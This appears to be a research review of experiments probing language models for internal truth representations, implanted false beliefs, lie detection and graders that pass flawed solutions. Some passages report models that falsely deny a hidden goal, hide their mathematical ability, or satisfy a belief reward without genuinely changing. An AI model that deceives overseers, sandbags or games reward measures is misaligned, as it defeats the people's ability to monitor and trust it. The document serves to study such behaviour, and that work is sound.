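In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers in some contexts. They fine-tuned eight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a plausible rule that is often wrong when it contained the name Bob. Under Bob's rules, for instance, a city is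 in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and a sum is correct if it equals the true total with its first digit raised by one.

The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either one. Bob's prompts separate the two, because a probe that reads the correct answer will contradict the model's output whenever Bob's rule is wrong.

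In the middle layers, the probes usually still detected the correct answer. The researchers measured this with the *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful contexts and the truthful ones. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then scored 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between probes trained on Bob's wrong labels (0.53) and probes trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions (0.87).

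In later layers, closer to the output, the probes sometimes followed Bob's wrong answer instead. A researcher who probes one of these layers could therefore wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer where a probe performs nearly as well on Alice's prompts as it does at its best layer. This method requires no correct labels for Bob's prompts.

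*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines the same ambiguity in a model that learned to deceive through rewards. It fits a probe on a mixture of contexts, so that the correct answer and the model's output differ in some of the probe's training data. This removes the ambiguity, but the researcher has to know the correct answers in some cases where the model gives wrong ones.

Quirky models are an easy case, because their training rewarded the correct answer whenever the prompt named Alice. A model trained on thousands of documents that all assert a falsehood gets no such training. Bob's rule for addition also depends on the truth, since the model needs the true total to change its first digit. That dependence can't explain the whole result, though, because a city's longitude doesn't indicate its hemisphere, and the best method recovered more of the gap on that question (92%) than on addition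 (81%).

The hemisphere questions ask whether Bob *thinks* a city is in the northern hemisphere, so a model that answers by Bob's rule is reporting his opinion accurately. The experiment shows that activations can contain the truth while a model outputs something else, but it provides less evidence that the model disbelieves what it asserts.

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that needs no examples of wrong answers. It learns the usual pattern of probe scores across the layers for Alice's easy questions and flags prompts whose scores depart from that pattern. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. One version still scored about 0.8 on the three question sets where the models answered Alice and Bob similarly, so part of the signal may come from the change of name.

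### Truth probes on implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues used probes on models that had learned a falsehood from synthetic documents. They trained their standard probe to separate true from false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions. They then gave it pairs of statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the true answer. They counted the implanted claim as believed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false.

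Probe results showed that, in the document-trained models, the activations for most implanted falsehoods resembled those for known truths, and the activations for the truths they had replaced resembled those for known falsehoods. The exceptions were the most egregious claims.

However, the probe gave similar readings for models that had only received the claim in a system prompt, and those models often dropped the claim when challenged. A standard probe therefore doesn't distinguish claims that a model will keep defending from claims it will soon drop. The probe may be detecting what the model is about to output, as probes sometimes did in the later layers of the quirky models. Or the model may represent the claim as true while the prompt is in place.

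The researchers also ran a stricter test called *adversarial probing*. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and included in the test 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. This probe's training data included other implanted falsehoods, whereas the standard probe's covered only general knowledge.

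Adversarial probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about plausible events before it. The original model had no information against the post-cutoff claims, so there may have been no disbelief to find.

Slocum and colleagues describe the missed claims as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge. The test shows only that a direction learned from the other 59 subjects did not work on the one left out. Another direction, or a nonlinear classifier, might still separate these claims from the truth.

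### Why a detectable difference may not be disbelief

The adversarial probes' successes are also hard to interpret, because a probe can use any consistent difference between true and false items. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so a model could associate an implanted claim with surprise without treating it as false. Some true claims are also surprising, such as the claim that bananas are slightly radioactive.

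The 20 implanted true facts were meant to reduce this problem. They had also gone through the implanting process, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that a fact was implanted. When the researchers removed these facts from the probe's training, the probe identified the falsehoods about pre-cutoff events more easily, which suggests it was then relying partly on traces of the process. Even with these facts included, documents about a false fact may differ in tone from documents about a true one.

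Slocum and colleagues examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into many features. The probe relied on features for truth and falsity, but also on features for hypothetical scenarios and for what the researchers call "normalness". The model may therefore have represented some of the implanted claims as unusual or hypothetical rather than false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, a doubt that the pendulum misprint also raised.

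An internal difference is more informative if it predicts something else about the model. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on various false facts and measured how strongly the truth still outweighed the falsehood inside each resulting model. Every model asserted its falsehood. Those that retained more of the truth were also more misaligned, meaning they behaved less as developers would want. This is evidence that models with the same stated conclusion can have internal differences that predict their behaviour. But the comparison is between different false facts, and those that left more of the truth in place may have affected behaviour for other reasons.

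Training on falsehoods can also shrink the difference between a model's activations for true and false statements in general, making them harder for a probe to tell apart. The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this on two small Llama models, using 40 simple statements such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average probabilities a probe gave to true and false statements differed by 0.88 before the training and by 0.67 to 0.78 after it, depending on the implanted falsehood. The decline persisted when the author trained a new probe on the altered model.

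Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. The mathematics control suggests that any large change of subject might shrink the gap, although the post attributes the decline to false facts specifically. The gap shrank mostly because true statements scored lower in the 8-billion-parameter model, and mostly because false statements scored higher in the 3-billion-parameter model.

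Sutradhar and Roger found the second pattern in their test of real and fictional names. After models were trained on a single falsehood, the average probability they gave to newly invented names being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while the average for the real names paired with them barely changed.

### One model that accepts any fact

Those models were the baseline for Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment, in which they trained a single model to accept any claim placed in its prompt. For each of many claims, they put the claim inside a tag in the system prompt, followed it with a document that treated the claim as true, and trained Qwen3-8B to predict the document. They included some true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also used examples with an empty tag, an irrelevant claim or no tag to train the model to answer as it had before.

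The researchers wanted the model to treat the tagged claim as its own knowledge, so they did not count responses containing "the provided facts state" as belief. Their *belief rate* is the share of responses that act on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims the model had not trained on, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

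The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which made them easier to accept. On claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

The model's belief was also weaker than that of a model trained on a single claim. It more often gave up the claim when a question assumed the truth, or when the user twice objected that reliable sources contradicted it. The method worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or more facts, that model acted on the tagged claim about 90% of the time, but no more than 20% of the time did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the tag.

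### Reading falsity with the Jacobian lens

A model could learn to act on a claim, and to stop mentioning the prompt, while still representing the claim as false. Sutradhar and Roger looked for this with the *Jacobian lens*, a method for turning a model's intermediate activations into words. If *h* is the activation at a middle layer, the lens multiplies it by a Jacobian *J*, a matrix that approximates how changes in *h* affect the final layer. It then converts *Jh* into a score for each token, using the same step the model uses to produce its output.

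The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens expressed falsity, such as "wrong", "mistaken" or their Chinese equivalents, and averaged the counts over the middle layers. The table gives the counts from just after the model has read the claim, before any question.

| Model | Claim in the prompt | Average falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
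| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false claim | The same claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false claim | False claims implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | False | 0.013 |

The model trained on one false claim showed no sign of falsity when it read that claim, but it did when it read other false claims. This supports the view that document training can change what a model represents as true as well as what it outputs. The lens may have worked less well on the altered models, so the researchers fitted a new one to each model and got the same results.

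The lens also showed that the models trained to accept tagged claims had become less likely to represent ordinary false statements as false, even outside the tag. When the researchers put such statements in the system prompt without a tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained models.

A low count does not by itself show that a belief is robust. Across 80 false claims, the model trained to accept tagged claims had low falsity counts, but it still asserted the claim after two objections in only 47% of conversations. The counts also did not predict which claims it would keep (correlation 0.03, interval −0.20 to 0.26). It may have abandoned the others because it deferred to the sources the user mentioned, without representing the claims as false. Or it may have represented its doubts in a form that a list of 50 words doesn't capture.

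### Training against a measure of belief

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt. A second model checked each response, including the chain of thought, and rewarded only those that acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. This raised the belief rate to about that of the single-claim models on some tests.

The researchers warn that this makes the belief rate harder to trust. Before the reinforcement learning, a phrase such as "the provided facts state" was evidence that the model was treating the claim as something it had been told. Penalising the phrase removes this evidence, whether or not the model has come to treat the claim as knowledge. Testing on kinds of question not used in training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a habit of not mentioning the prompt can carry over to new questions.

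In their failed attempts, the model satisfied the measure without changing as intended. In one run with a higher learning rate, the model almost stopped reasoning and its belief rate reached 1.0. Under an earlier version of the reward, 17% of the responses that passed were not genuine cases of belief.

The reward did not include the Jacobian lens, so the lens provides a more independent check. But its falsity counts were already near zero before reinforcement learning, so they could hardly fall further. After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to stand by claims with higher counts when the user objected (a correlation of −0.37), so the lens still gave some information about belief. If developers rewarded low falsity counts, the lens would be open to the same objection as the belief rate.

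### Lie detectors on new kinds of lie

A broader approach is to train a detector on many cases where a model says something it appears to disbelieve. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled responses from open-weight models in 12 settings. They asked a model a question neutrally, then again under pressure, for instance by giving it the role of a company spokesperson. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels.

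Fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Larger models often did better without fine-tuning, and Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had.

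The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like. Training a detector on cases where a model falsely denied that it could make pictures out of text characters helped the detector recognise deliberately bad chess moves, since both involve pretending to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies did not help it recognise lies told while playing a role.

Detectors that read activations have had mixed results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect cases where a model agrees with a user against its own view, and that probes trained on those cases fail on factual truth. Training a probe on all the paper's kinds of truth produced a direction that worked across them, but this is easier than recognising a kind of lie absent from training.

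*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more encouraging. Its probes were trained only on what the paper calls contextual falsehoods, but they also detected falsehoods about the models themselves. In one model with a hidden goal, they detected 94% of its false denials to "enterprise" customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of its false denials to "free" customers. They also did poorly on a model trained to hide its mathematical ability, where their AUROC was 0.63.

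The result for free customers could mean that the probes failed. It could also mean that the model did not represent the goal as its own in that setting, in which case its denial wasn't a lie and the label was wrong.

The same uncertainty affects Hopkins and colleagues' labels. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them, and one person checked its judgement on ten or fewer examples of each kind. In some cases, the model being tested may have had no access to the cause of its answer. For example, some models chose a wrong option because a star marked it, then justified the choice without mentioning the star. If they produced the justification without using any information about the star's influence, as they may have, there would be no disbelief to detect.

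*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that this problem is hard to avoid. To test whether a detector recognises disbelief, researchers need examples of a model saying something they are confident it disbelieves. The usual evidence is that the model says something different in another context, but a prompt can change what a model believes as well as what it says.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, but when a prompt gave it a role in a less plausible story, it almost always dropped the role when told to stop role-playing. The researchers think Gemini may have come to believe it was Qwen. If so, a test that labelled the claim as a lie would wrongly penalise a detector that classified it as honest.

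The paper attributes a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict the model's behaviour. By that standard, a probe reading is evidence of disbelief if it predicts, for instance, that the model will reject the claim in a critique or a debate. Sutradhar and Roger ran this kind of test when they compared falsity counts with the claims a model kept, and the result depended on how they had trained the model.

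Researchers can test error detection without first determining what a model believes, because measuring hit and false-alarm rates only requires knowing which claims are false.

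## Right answers supported by bad reasoning

Researchers can also test a model with a bad argument for a true conclusion. Since the model would give the same answer itself, it has no false belief to overcome and only has to detect that the argument doesn't establish the conclusion.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built such a test from mathematics problems that reasoning models can nearly always solve. The models often gave full marks to flawed solutions to the same problems. The *production-evaluation gap* is the difference between a model's accuracy at solving problems and its accuracy at judging solutions.

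### Why the answer has to be right

A grader can judge a solution by checking whether each step follows from what came before it, or by solving the problem again and comparing answers. Both methods reject a solution with a wrong answer and accept a sound one, so a correct verdict in either case doesn't show which method the grader used. The methods give different verdicts only when a solution reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

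Sun and colleagues collected 1,001 solutions that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning in a dataset called Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR). They also assembled two control sets, one in which the answer and reasoning are both right and one in which both are wrong.

| Set | Solutions | Verdict from comparing answers | Verdict from checking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, flawed reasoning (VAIR) | 1,001 | Accept | Reject |
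| Right answer, sound reasoning | 861 | Accept | Accept |
| Wrong answer, flawed reasoning | 861 | Reject | Reject |

A grader that only compared answers would score 100% on both control sets and 0% on VAIR.

### Four kinds of flaw

The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), the harder MATH collection, and the more recent ProcessBench. The researchers introduced four kinds of flaw and checked every altered item by hand.

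A *missing premise* is created by removing a fact from the problem without changing the solution. The problem then has no definite answer, and the solution relies on a number the problem no longer gives.

Solutions with *missing reasoning* had an essential step deleted. One problem asks for the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bike ride, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The altered solution states that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the answer as 25 miles without showing the subtraction of 15 from 40.

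*Shuffled reasoning* has its steps in random order. One solution starts by adding 22 and 11 hours of television and only later explains where those numbers came from.

For *circular reasoning*, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote solutions that state the right answer in academic language without deriving it. In one problem, firefighters want to raise $6,300 and have collected $2,100 in three hours. At that rate of $700 an hour, they need nine hours in total. The circular solution cites a "Principle of Constant Proportionality", calls the relation between money and time "a self-referential property", and presents nine hours as certain. It never works out the hourly rate, and the same paragraph would support ten hours equally well.

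OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b flagged the missing hourly rate and incomplete justification when it graded this solution, but passed it anyway because the answer was correct.

### How the models scored

In the main test, each model graded solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant entirely correct with no flaw in the reasoning. The models received six graded examples and instructions to grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning. Any grade below 3 counted as detecting a flaw, so accuracy on VAIR is a hit rate, and the share of sound solutions graded below 3 is a false-alarm rate.

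Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. On VAIR, OpenAI's o1 scored 25.2%, GPT-5 51.6%, DeepSeek R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5 83.4%, the highest score. The revised paper's abstract gives 52% as the lowest score of a frontier model, which excludes o1, the oldest of these models. When models objected to a solution, they usually gave it 0 or 1, so leniency about flaws they had noticed doesn't explain most of the failures.

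The first version of the paper covered six of the models. Each graded at least 91.9% of the sound solutions correctly, and at least 95.8% of the solutions with wrong answers. GPT-5 therefore flagged at most 8.1% of the sound solutions, compared with about half of those that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. It can't have been grading on the answer alone, because the answer was right in both sets.

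The frontier models detected most of the circular solutions but did much worse on shuffled and missing steps. Unclear instructions are unlikely to explain the failures on shuffled steps, because one of the six examples was a scrambled solution scored 1. GPT-5.4 still gave full marks to the scrambled solution to the television problem. It solved the problem, confirmed each number and commented that the order was "not ideal".

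The production-evaluation gap may be smaller than it appears, because the solving and grading tests used different standards. A model passed the solving test if its final answer was right, whatever its reasoning, but passed the grading test only if it identified flaws in the reasoning. Some of its own solutions might also have failed if their reasoning had been checked.

### The same task for people

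Sun and colleagues gave a smaller version of the test to 195 adults in the United States. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three from each set, using the same instructions and examples as the models. All the problems came from GSM8K. Participants could use a calculator but not an AI system, and earned a small bonus for each correct item.

The participants solved 80.8% of the problems and detected 74.5% of the flawed solutions, a gap of 6.3 percentage points. The researchers relate this to a theory in cognitive science that people evolved to be vigilant about other people's arguments and that they are typically better at evaluating reasoning than producing it. The small gap is consistent with some vigilance, but the participants were slightly worse at grading than at solving.

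Part of people's advantage over the models came from stricter grading. People gave less than full marks to 16.9% of the sound solutions, about twice the highest rate among the six models in the first version. Subtracting the percentage of sound solutions marked down from the percentage of flawed ones marked down gives about 58 points for people, at least 43 for GPT-5 and at least 70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By this measure, people's lead over GPT-5 falls from 23 points to 14 or less, and Gemini does better than people. The models also had to grade the harder MATH problems, on which they made more mistakes.

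People graded solutions faster than they solved problems, but the models wrote more tokens when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems. The models' grading failures therefore don't come simply from too little effort. A model that re-solves the problem and compares its work with the solution could write a great deal without checking whether each step follows from the previous ones.

### Solving first and confirming afterwards

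Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to an *answer confirmation bias*. In their account, the model works out the answer, finds the same answer in the solution, and then judges the solution's reasoning too favourably.

The first evidence comes from the chains of thought that models wrote while grading. A second language model classified these by whether the grader first solved the problem itself or went through the given solution line by line, and by whether the grader rejected the flaw, missed it, or noticed something odd and made up an excuse for it. The graders often solved the problem first, and they often missed or excused the flaw.

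DeepSeek R1 excused an omission in the solution about Henry's bicycle trip. It detected that the solution never mentioned the 15 miles, but wrote that the student must have subtracted them "internally", called the omission minor and gave full marks.

This classification can't show that solving first caused the failures, partly because the researchers included poor checking in their definition of "independent solving". Their instructions describe it as getting the answer, matching it to the student's, and then glossing over the student's steps. A grader that solved the problem first and then checked the steps carefully doesn't fit this description.

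The labels are also noisy. In the revised paper, the researchers labelled 100 chains of thought by hand and agreed with the model about the method in 73 cases. Given how often each label occurred, they would have agreed in about 51 by chance. For closed models, the researchers had only a summary of the chain of thought.

### What the probes show

The researchers next looked for signs of the flaws in the activations of open-weight models. They divided the solutions into sound ones that the model accepted, flawed ones that it rejected, and flawed ones that it accepted. They trained a linear probe to separate the first two groups, using activations from the end of the solution, just before the model began its evaluation. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe reached about 89% accuracy on new solutions from those groups. On the flawed solutions that the model had accepted, its accuracy fell below 50%.

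Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the right answer corrupts the model's representation of the reasoning. But the model's verdict was correct in both training groups, so the probe could have learned to predict the verdict instead of the truth. Such a probe would fail whenever the model was about to accept a flawed solution, even if the activations also contained evidence of the flaw. The probes on Mallen and colleagues' quirky models had the same problem with Alice's prompts.

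The same ambiguity affects a second experiment, in which probes read the activations at ten points in the chain of thought. For the flawed solutions that fooled gpt-oss-20b, the estimated probability that the model represented the solution as valid started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The rise might show the right answer gradually overriding an early doubt, but it might equally show the model settling on a verdict, since the researchers had selected solutions that it ended up accepting.

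A probe trained on all three groups avoids this problem because the truth and the verdict differ in some of its training examples. The paper reports that this probe also stayed near chance on the solutions that fooled gpt-oss-20b, and concludes that the activations for these solutions were not linearly separable from the activations for sound reasoning. But the revised appendix breaks down the results of such a probe by type of flaw, and the conclusion doesn't hold for every type.

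| Flaw | gpt-oss-20b's verdicts correct | Probe on gpt-oss-20b correct | Qwen3-235B's verdicts correct | Probe on Qwen3-235B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

When the reasoning was shuffled, gpt-oss-20b rejected 22.8% of the flawed solutions, while the probe identified 84.0%. If both figures describe the same solutions, the probe must have identified at least 79% of those the model failed to reject, even if it also identified every one the model rejected. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about the shuffling that didn't affect the model's verdict.

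This still doesn't show that the model represented those solutions as invalid. A scrambled solution often ends on an intermediate step, and a probe could detect that unusual ending. The breakdown also gives no false-alarm rates, so some of the probe's apparent advantage could come from flagging more solutions of every kind. For missing premises, the probe on gpt-oss-20b did no better than the model's own verdicts, which suggests the model often failed to detect the omission at all.

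### Changing the answer inside the model

A probe can't show whether the answer affects the verdict, so the researchers used *causal patching*, which replaces some of a model's activations with activations from a different input and measures how its output changes. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made a copy of each with the final answer raised by one, so the copy of the fundraiser solution ended in 10 instead of 9. They ran the model on the copy and stored its activations at the answer. Then they ran it on the original solution, replaced the activations at the answer with the stored ones, and let the model write its evaluation.

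Patching at every layer changed the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect" in 80.5% of cases for Qwen3-0.6B, 52.2% for Qwen3-4B and 55.6% for gpt-oss-20b. Patching only the layer where the probe was most accurate changed 47.2%, 27.6% and 14.2% of the verdicts, respectively. For Qwen3-235B, a much larger model added in the revision, patching changed 40% to 46% of the verdicts, depending on the kind of flaw.

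These results show that the answer influences the verdict, but not that a right answer had been preventing the model from detecting the flaw. The patched answer is wrong, so a careful grader and a grader that ignores the reasoning should both reject the solution. In one published example, gpt-oss-20b first accepted a circular solution to an algebra problem. After the patch, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and did not object to the circular argument.

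The chains of thought also showed more tracing of steps and fewer blind approvals. But a grader that finds a wrong answer has a reason to go back and look for the mistake that produced it, so these changes don't show how carefully it would read a solution if it had no information about the answer.

It is also surprising that gpt-oss-20b still accepted about 44% of the solutions after the patch at every layer, although they now ended in a wrong answer. This may be because the right number often appeared elsewhere in the solution, where the researchers had not changed it. For example, the circular solution to the fundraiser problem mentions "a 9-hour commitment" before its final line, and gpt-oss-20b still approved it when the patch effectively changed the final answer to 10.

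A stronger test would hide every mention of the answer and check whether the model rejects the reasoning more often. It would also ask the model to locate the error, so that rejecting a solution for the wrong reason didn't count as a success.

### Whether the flaws are really errors

How to interpret the scores also depends on whether the altered solutions are really wrong. Human accuracy on missing steps was close to 50%, which the paper describes as close to chance. Participants weren't guessing, since they marked down only about 17% of the sound solutions, and many did respond to the gap. But about half of their grades treated a solution with a missing step as flawless, so it isn't obvious that a model is wrong to do the same.

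Written mathematics always leaves out some steps, and how much a writer may omit depends on the reader. In the solution about Henry's trip, anyone who has read the problem can see that 40 − 15 = 25. Some teachers might take off a mark for not showing the subtraction. The rubric lists "logical leaps" among its reasons for a grade of 1, but none of the six examples shows a missing step.

The rubric leaves less room to dispute that shuffled solutions are flawed, because the instructions include an example. But every calculation in them can be correct, and a reader can put the lines back in order. Circular solutions have the clearest flaw, since they contain no argument for the answer, and models detected them most reliably.

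A problem with a missing premise has no definite answer, so trying to solve it again from the text alone should help a model detect the flaw. The model might still accept the solution if it took the missing number from the solution or remembered the original problem from its training text. The second possibility is realistic because GSM8K and MATH are old and widely used.

None of VAIR's four alterations inserts a false calculation, so it provides little evidence about whether models can detect a false step in a solution with a right answer. Most people would expect a mathematics grader to find that kind of error. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tested this with linear equations. For example, a sound solution to 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 reduces it to 2x = −12 and concludes that x = −6. The version with an error reduces it to 2x = −10 but still concludes that x = −6.

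gpt-oss-20b, which accepted so many VAIR solutions, rejected 98.3% of these and only 1.7% of sound solutions in the same standard form. A right answer doesn't generally prevent this model from noticing a false step. The equations are simple, though, and the altered solution contains two visible errors, since −10 is wrong and x = −6 doesn't follow from 2x = −10.

Performance fell sharply when the solutions took an unusual but valid route, such as doubling both sides of the equation before simplifying. The model rejected 72.0% of the solutions that had a false step but a right answer, but it also rejected 75.6% of the sound ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information about whether the reasoning was valid. Two other reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning, rejected about 84% and 85% of the sound solutions in unusual form.

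Those false alarms could occur if the grader compares each solution with the one it would have written. It would then mark an unfamiliar method as wrong even if every step were valid. It might also fail to detect a missing or misplaced step if the numbers matched its own, which might account for some of the VAIR results. A bias towards accepting right answers can't explain the false alarms.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that models used as verifiers more often err towards accepting flawed solutions. It also finds that a verifier's tendency to accept or reject a step is encoded in its activations at the paragraph break before its comment on that step. In one example, altering these activations made a verifier reject a false step it had accepted and correctly locate the error. This suggests that verifiers miss some errors because they are too reluctant to reject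 steps, which developers may be able to adjust without teaching them more mathematics.

### Models trained to score each step

A *verifier* is a model trained to judge whether a solution or proof is sound. One common type, the *process reward model*, scores every step instead of only the final answer, so one might expect it to do better on VAIR. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and counted a solution as flawed if any step scored below 0.5.

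The model detected 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those in VAIR, and it wrongly flagged 20.7% of the sound solutions. It detected 91.0% of the circular solutions and 49.1% of those with missing steps. In the revised paper, the researchers added two more process reward models and Jev, which assigns probabilities to grades for the whole solution. The four models detected between 41.6% and 67.8% of the solutions in VAIR, and between 18% and 49% of those with missing steps.

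One possible reason is that the models evaluate each step too much in isolation. The line "So, Henry traveled 25 miles between his first and second stops" is true, and a model can detect the problem only by checking whether the earlier lines support it. Shuffled solutions are difficult for the same reason, because each line may be correct on its own.

Sun and colleagues also suspect the labels used to train these models. Developers often create step labels by *Monte Carlo estimation*, in which another model continues the solution several times from a given step and a program checks the final answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one version that uses eight continuations and labels the step correct if any of them reaches the right answer. If the model recovers from a bad step in only 20% of its attempts,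 this method will still label the step correct about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸).

A step in a solution can be labeled by whether another model reaches the right answer from it. *SCAN* (2025) explains that a process reward model trained on these labels learns to estimate whether that other model can succeed from a given step. A better problem solver can recover from more mistakes, so its labels are less useful for detecting errors. A missing or misplaced step would be especially easy to recover from.

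Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared several sources of training labels. On a test of finding the first wrong step in solutions to olympiad problems, a model trained on about 264,000 examples with human labels found 35.7% of the errors and accepted 87.3% of the sound solutions. A model trained on 860,000 examples with Monte Carlo labels found 12.7% of the errors and accepted 41.3% of the sound solutions.

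The difference disappeared when the researchers used the models to pick the best of eight solutions and scored only the final answer. The model with Monte Carlo labels averaged 65.9% over seven sets of problems, compared with 64.9% for the one with human labels. A developer who saw only this result would conclude that the two models were about equally good.

This explanation is a weaker fit than it first appears for the process reward models that Sun and colleagues tested. Before releasing their Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues developed a filter that kept only examples where Monte Carlo estimation and a language model acting as judge agreed on the location of the error. This filter should have removed many bad labels. But if the judge also tended to accept missing steps, the two methods would agree on the wrong label and the filter would keep it.

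### Whether outcome rewards are to blame

Sun and colleagues interpret the production-evaluation gap as a result of training with outcome rewards. They compared finished models but didn't vary the training, and they acknowledge that this leaves their explanation untested.

The scores don't clearly support the explanation that training for right answers damages a model's ability to judge reasoning. If it did, more of this training should widen the gap. Yet o1, from 2024, had by far the lowest score on VAIR, and Claude Fable 5, from 2026, had the highest. This comparison can't rule the explanation out, because the two models come from different companies and differ in much besides their rewards. Newer models may have had other training that taught them to criticise solutions.

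By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding right answers indirectly encourages sound reasoning. Both effects could occur together, since a model might learn to write better arguments without learning to examine others' arguments. Separating the two effects requires experiments that start from the same model and change only the reward.

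## Whether models retract their own wrong answers

Sun and colleagues tested graders on solutions that somebody else had supplied. Models also make errors of their own, and users often don't ask them to check. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, define a *retraction* as a model's immediate and unprompted acknowledgement that the answer it has just given is wrong. The model doesn't have to supply the right answer.

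### Answers that contradict the model's own knowledge

A model may fail to retract a wrong answer because it doesn't know the answer is wrong. To rule this out, Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that the same model contradicted in a separate conversation. One set of questions asked for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. If the model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where she was born, and kept the answer only if the model's replies showed that she didn't fit the question. The other set asked for the child of a celebrity's little-known parent, which is hard for models even when they can name the celebrity's parents.

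Yang and Jia then placed each answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue writing. A larger model classified whether the continuation retracted the answer, and its labels matched human labels in 77 of 80 cases.

Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers about birthplaces and 15% of those about celebrities' children. Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B retracted 11% and 13% of their wrong answers about birthplaces, and under 3% of those about celebrities' children. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters retracted 53% of its wrong answers about birthplaces. These rates probably overstate how often the models retract wrong answers in general, because the test left out errors that the models lacked the knowledge to recognise.

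Models fail to retract wrong answers partly because the answers are their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) uses the term "blind spot" for a model's failure to correct errors in its own output when it can correct the same errors in text from an outside source, and reports a rate of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% for 14 open models, which fell by 89.3%, to about 7%, when the word "Wait" was added after the error. The models therefore had much of the ability they needed to correct themselves. But "Wait" also hints at an error, and these figures don't include false alarms.

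### Belief at the moment of answering

Yang and Jia used linear probes to test whether the models represented their unretracted answers as true or false. They trained the probes on right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the activations just after the models' own answers.

The probes were poor at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers it would retract. Yang and Jia conclude that the model's "momentary" belief about an answer often contradicts its knowledge, and that it retracts an answer only when, at that moment, it believes the answer is wrong.

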